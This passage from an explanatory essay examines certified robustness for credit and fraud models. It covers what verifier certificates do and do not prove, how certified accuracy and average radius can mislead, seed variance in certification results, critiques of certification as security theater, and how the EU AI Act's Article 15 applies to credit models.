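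| Months since last missed payment | 0 to 72 | 3.6 months | A register two months out of date | Yes |
| Age | 18 to 88 | 3.5 years | None, because the bank checks identity papers | Not needed |
| Employment status | Five one-hot columns | No switch | A lost job, or an invented one | No |

The certificate covers only two clerical errors on the list. The supplier could still truthfully claim that all columns can change, since each employment column may move by 0.05. But if the trees split those columns at 0.5, a move that small doesn't change any applicant's employment status.

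Some of the changes a certificate misses don't count against the model. A lost job may rightly change the decision, but an overstated income or a missing register entry should not. A supplier who attributes all three to "an adversary" hasn't worked out what the model should do in each case.

The last question needs the counts behind the percentage.

| | 950 repaid loans | 50 defaults |
|---|---|---|
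| Correct prediction | 925 | 20 |
| Correct and certified | 910 | 10 |
| Wrong and certified | 5 | 28 |

The verifier certified 953 predictions, so a supplier who counted stable predictions would have advertised 95%. Of those certificates, 28 validly prove that the model would still approve people who defaulted if their figures changed slightly. The 92% figure excludes these 28, but almost all the predictions it counts are for repaid loans, and a model that approved everyone would score 95% at any radius.

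A statement that doesn't overreach would be longer and less impressive:

> We ran an exact verifier on 1,000 loans made in 2024, of which 950 were repaid and 50 defaulted. For at least 910 of the repaid loans and 10 of the defaults, the model's prediction was correct and the verifier proved that it would stay the same if recorded income were wrong by up to 10,000 euros and, simultaneously, the time since the last missed payment were wrong by up to three months. The proof does not cover a loan missing from the register, a change of employment status or a larger error in income. It applies only to this trained model and these loans, which include no refused applicants.

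To make a stronger claim, the supplier would have to rerun the verifier on a box that holds age fixed and allows one more loan, and the certified share might well fall.

### What a percentage can hide

The problem with the default figures gets worse as the important class gets rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model that always predicts "no fraud" is correct on 9,900 of them, and because its prediction never changes, its certified accuracy is 99% for every radius and every other perturbation set. A useful detector that is certifiably correct on 60 of the fraudulent payments and 9,700 of the legitimate ones has a certified accuracy of 97.6%.

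Horváth and colleagues avoided this in their tests on Adult and Credit by reporting balanced certified accuracy, the mean of the two classes' figures. The smaller class makes up 24.6% and 29.6% of the training rows in those datasets, respectively. By that measure, the constant fraud model gets 50% and the useful detector 79%, while the credit model above falls from 92% to 57.9%. The mean still hides differences between the classes. A model with 57.9% on both classes would get the same score as one with 95.8% on repaid loans and 20% on defaults. That difference would matter to a bank, so it is better to publish both figures.

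An average radius can hide how poorly a model protects some applicants. If half the applicants have an r* of 0.10 and the other half 0.002, the average is 0.051. Half of them are practically unprotected, but a reader may conclude from the average that a typical applicant is safe at 0.05. A second model that gives everyone an r* of 0.045 has a lower average and no certificates at 0.05, but it protects the weaker half far better.

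Horváth and colleagues trained three stump ensembles on the breast-cancer data and smoothed them all with the same noise (σ = 1). They trained one with the exact distribution of the noise, one with noisy samples, and one with unaltered data.

| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact noise distribution | 0.675 | 100% | 97.1% | 86.1% | 30.7% |
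| Noisy samples | 0.567 | 99.3% | 95.6% | 75.2% | 8.8% |
| Unaltered data | 0.356 | 26.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |

The third model collapsed under the noise, probably by giving nearly every patient the same label. It classifies only a quarter of the patients correctly, but at radius 0.75 it has almost three times the certified accuracy of the second model. Its average radius is the lowest of the three because, by the usual convention, wrong predictions count as radius 0. Its average over correct predictions alone would be about 1.35, twice that of the best model. Readers should check whether an average radius includes wrong predictions, and look for the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius.

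### New applicants and retrained models

Each certificate covers only one row. The 92% may be a fair estimate of how often future applicants would get one, if they resemble the borrowers of 2024, but it guarantees nothing about any particular applicant. The bank would have to run the verifier on each new application, which is feasible for small tree ensembles, though the result would show only whether the prediction is stable. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a practitioner can act on is the absence of a certificate. A bank could send applications without a certificate to a loan officer.

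Some neural networks have a guarantee that covers all rows at once. The designer bounds how fast the network's output can change and lets the network abstain near the boundary between labels. Any two rows within distance ε then get the same label, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. The guarantee covers new applicants, but Cullen and colleagues note that the method supports fewer kinds of network and often certifies smaller radii than randomized smoothing. If the network abstains often, the bank needs another way to decide those cases.

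Each certificate also applies only to one trained model. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how certified robustness varies when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices in training. They trained ten small image networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and ten more to detect frost in pictures of Mars. They stopped training at a set accuracy, then tried to certify 100 test images per network under the L-infinity norm, with a limit of five minutes per image.

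| Images | Radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.057 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.057 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.057 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.198 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.198 points |

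Networks with almost the same accuracy thus differed greatly in certified robustness. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2 to 9.85 points and came without confidence intervals. If a supplier trains two models once each and reports that one is five points better, the difference may be due to the random seed.

The digit figures look extreme partly because the certified share falls steeply at these radii. The average drops by about 59 points between radius 0.006 and 0.008, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or a seventh of the radius, in how far a typical certificate reaches. Modest differences in the networks' margins therefore produce large differences in the percentage certified at a single radius, which is another reason to ask for the whole curve of certified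 share against radius.

Le and Cao argue that training many models and picking the one with the best score amounts to tuning on the test set. When they split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 for the digits but as little as 0.31 for Mars frost. Chance may explain some of the weak correlation, since each half had only 50 images and the networks mostly differed by only about six points. Either way, the remedy is to choose the model on one set of rows and report its score on another.

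The experiment covers ten seeds per dataset, one type of network and no tabular data, so the size of the effect on a credit model is unknown. Networks trained on tabular data also depend on random seeds, as do tree ensembles that sample rows or columns. Horváth and colleagues' training is deterministic, yet their Credit figures still changed when they split the data differently. The bank should ask how many training runs and splits the 92% is based on, and have the figure recalculated whenever the supplier retrains the model.

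### Whether certification adds security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Their first argument is that a wrong prediction or an already forged input can also get a certificate, which applies fully to tabular data.

They also argue that a radius means little without the data around it. A ball of radius 2 might contain every other row in the dataset or none. This applies to tables too, but a table's owner can easily provide that context by counting the other real rows in each ball and how many of those have a different true label.

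Cullen and colleagues' argument about mismatched norms matters less for tables than for images. If all d columns change at once, an L2 certificate of radius r covers changes of only up to r/√d in each. At a radius of 0.05, that is 0.011 per column in a table of 20 columns, and 0.0018 per pixel in an image of 784 pixels. An L-infinity certificate of radius 0.05 also covers every L2 or L1 change of size 0.05, because no column can move by more than the whole change. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an attacker can negate any certificate by working in another norm. The more serious problem for tables is that no small radius, in any norm, covers changes such as a switch of employment status.

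Publishing certificates can help an attacker, since someone who knows her row's radius knows which changes are too small to alter the prediction. One recommendation is to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For a lender, this conflicts with being open with honest applicants, who would benefit from the same information. An overall figure such as the 92% reveals little about any one row, so the bank can publish that and keep the individual radii private.

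Cullen and colleagues' last worry is that people who trust a certificate will neglect other protection. They offer no user study as evidence of this and rely on an analogy with privacy guarantees that have been used as advertising. Horváth and colleagues, who build certificates, similarly warn that their own results "could give practitioners a false sense of security". Cullen and colleagues grant that a partial guarantee is better than none, but think the harm from misplaced trust is likely to outweigh the benefit. That seems plausible for a buyer who sees only "92% certified", and much less so for one who has the longer statement above.

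### The case for norm balls

Norm balls are still useful despite these objections, and the alternatives also have weaknesses. Building a box of measurement errors requires someone who knows the instruments, and building a price list requires someone who knows the fraudsters. A causal set depends on equations that may be wrong. A norm ball requires only a scaled table and a radius, so an auditor can run the check as soon as the model arrives.

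A uniform ball also leaves the supplier less room to tailor the test. A supplier that writes the domain constraints or the price list can choose, honestly or not, ones that exclude the rows on which its model fails. An auditor who fixes one radius, one scaling and one set of test rows for every bidder can compare their models without first agreeing on what fraud costs. The comparison should use balanced figures, and it can still mislead, for example when one model relies heavily on categories that the ball never changes. But robustness to uniform balls can carry over to more realistic attackers, as it did on the spam-link data.

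The L-infinity ball also suits independent errors, once the engineer has divided each column by the size of its error. Le and Cao justify checking this ball by citing sensor noise and uncleaned data.

A norm-ball check is probably most useful when a model fails it. Suppose the verifier finds that raising an applicant's income by 40 euros alone turns a refusal into an approval, and that the same happens to a third of the applicants. This model is clearly fragile, even without a theory of fraud, and anyone can inspect the counterexamples because they are ordinary rows. The check is also fast, taking about a minute for 1,000 rows at the speed Chen and colleagues reported for the diabetes data. A sensible auditor would run it first, reject models that fail on realistic rows at tiny radii, and do the more demanding work on boxes, categories and costs for the rest. Passing the check is much weaker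 evidence, because the ball leaves out most of the changes that applicants and clerks make to the data.

### What EU law asks of a credit model

The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The instructions of use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

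The article names no norm, radius or other perturbation set, and doesn't mention certificates. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and a system that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. Until such a standard specifies a perturbation set, neither a supplier nor a regulator can cite a radius of 0.05 as the legal requirement.

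Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read "robustness" in the article as concerning unintended causes, such as a clerk's typing error, and "cybersecurity" as concerning deliberate ones. Most of what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity. The same verifier could provide evidence for both, using one box for errors and another for manipulation. An applicant who lies on her own form is harder to classify, because the bank invited her to fill it in and she may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

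Nolte and colleagues also point out that the duties apply to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. So a certificate for a model can be only part of the evidence for a credit system, which also includes the register, the document checks and the staff who review unusual cases. Those parts can protect against changes the model doesn't withstand, as when a clerk catches a forged payslip.

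The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties without changing the wording of Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, those uses include credit assessment, and the duties were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus cites the slow preparation of standards as one reason for the delay.

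It also adds a second route to compliance. A high-risk system that falls under Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, and meets the conditions in its Article 12(1) counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its provider could therefore satisfy that part without certifying any rows.

Credit models already in service when the duties begin are subject to them only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, although retraining can alter every certificate the model had.
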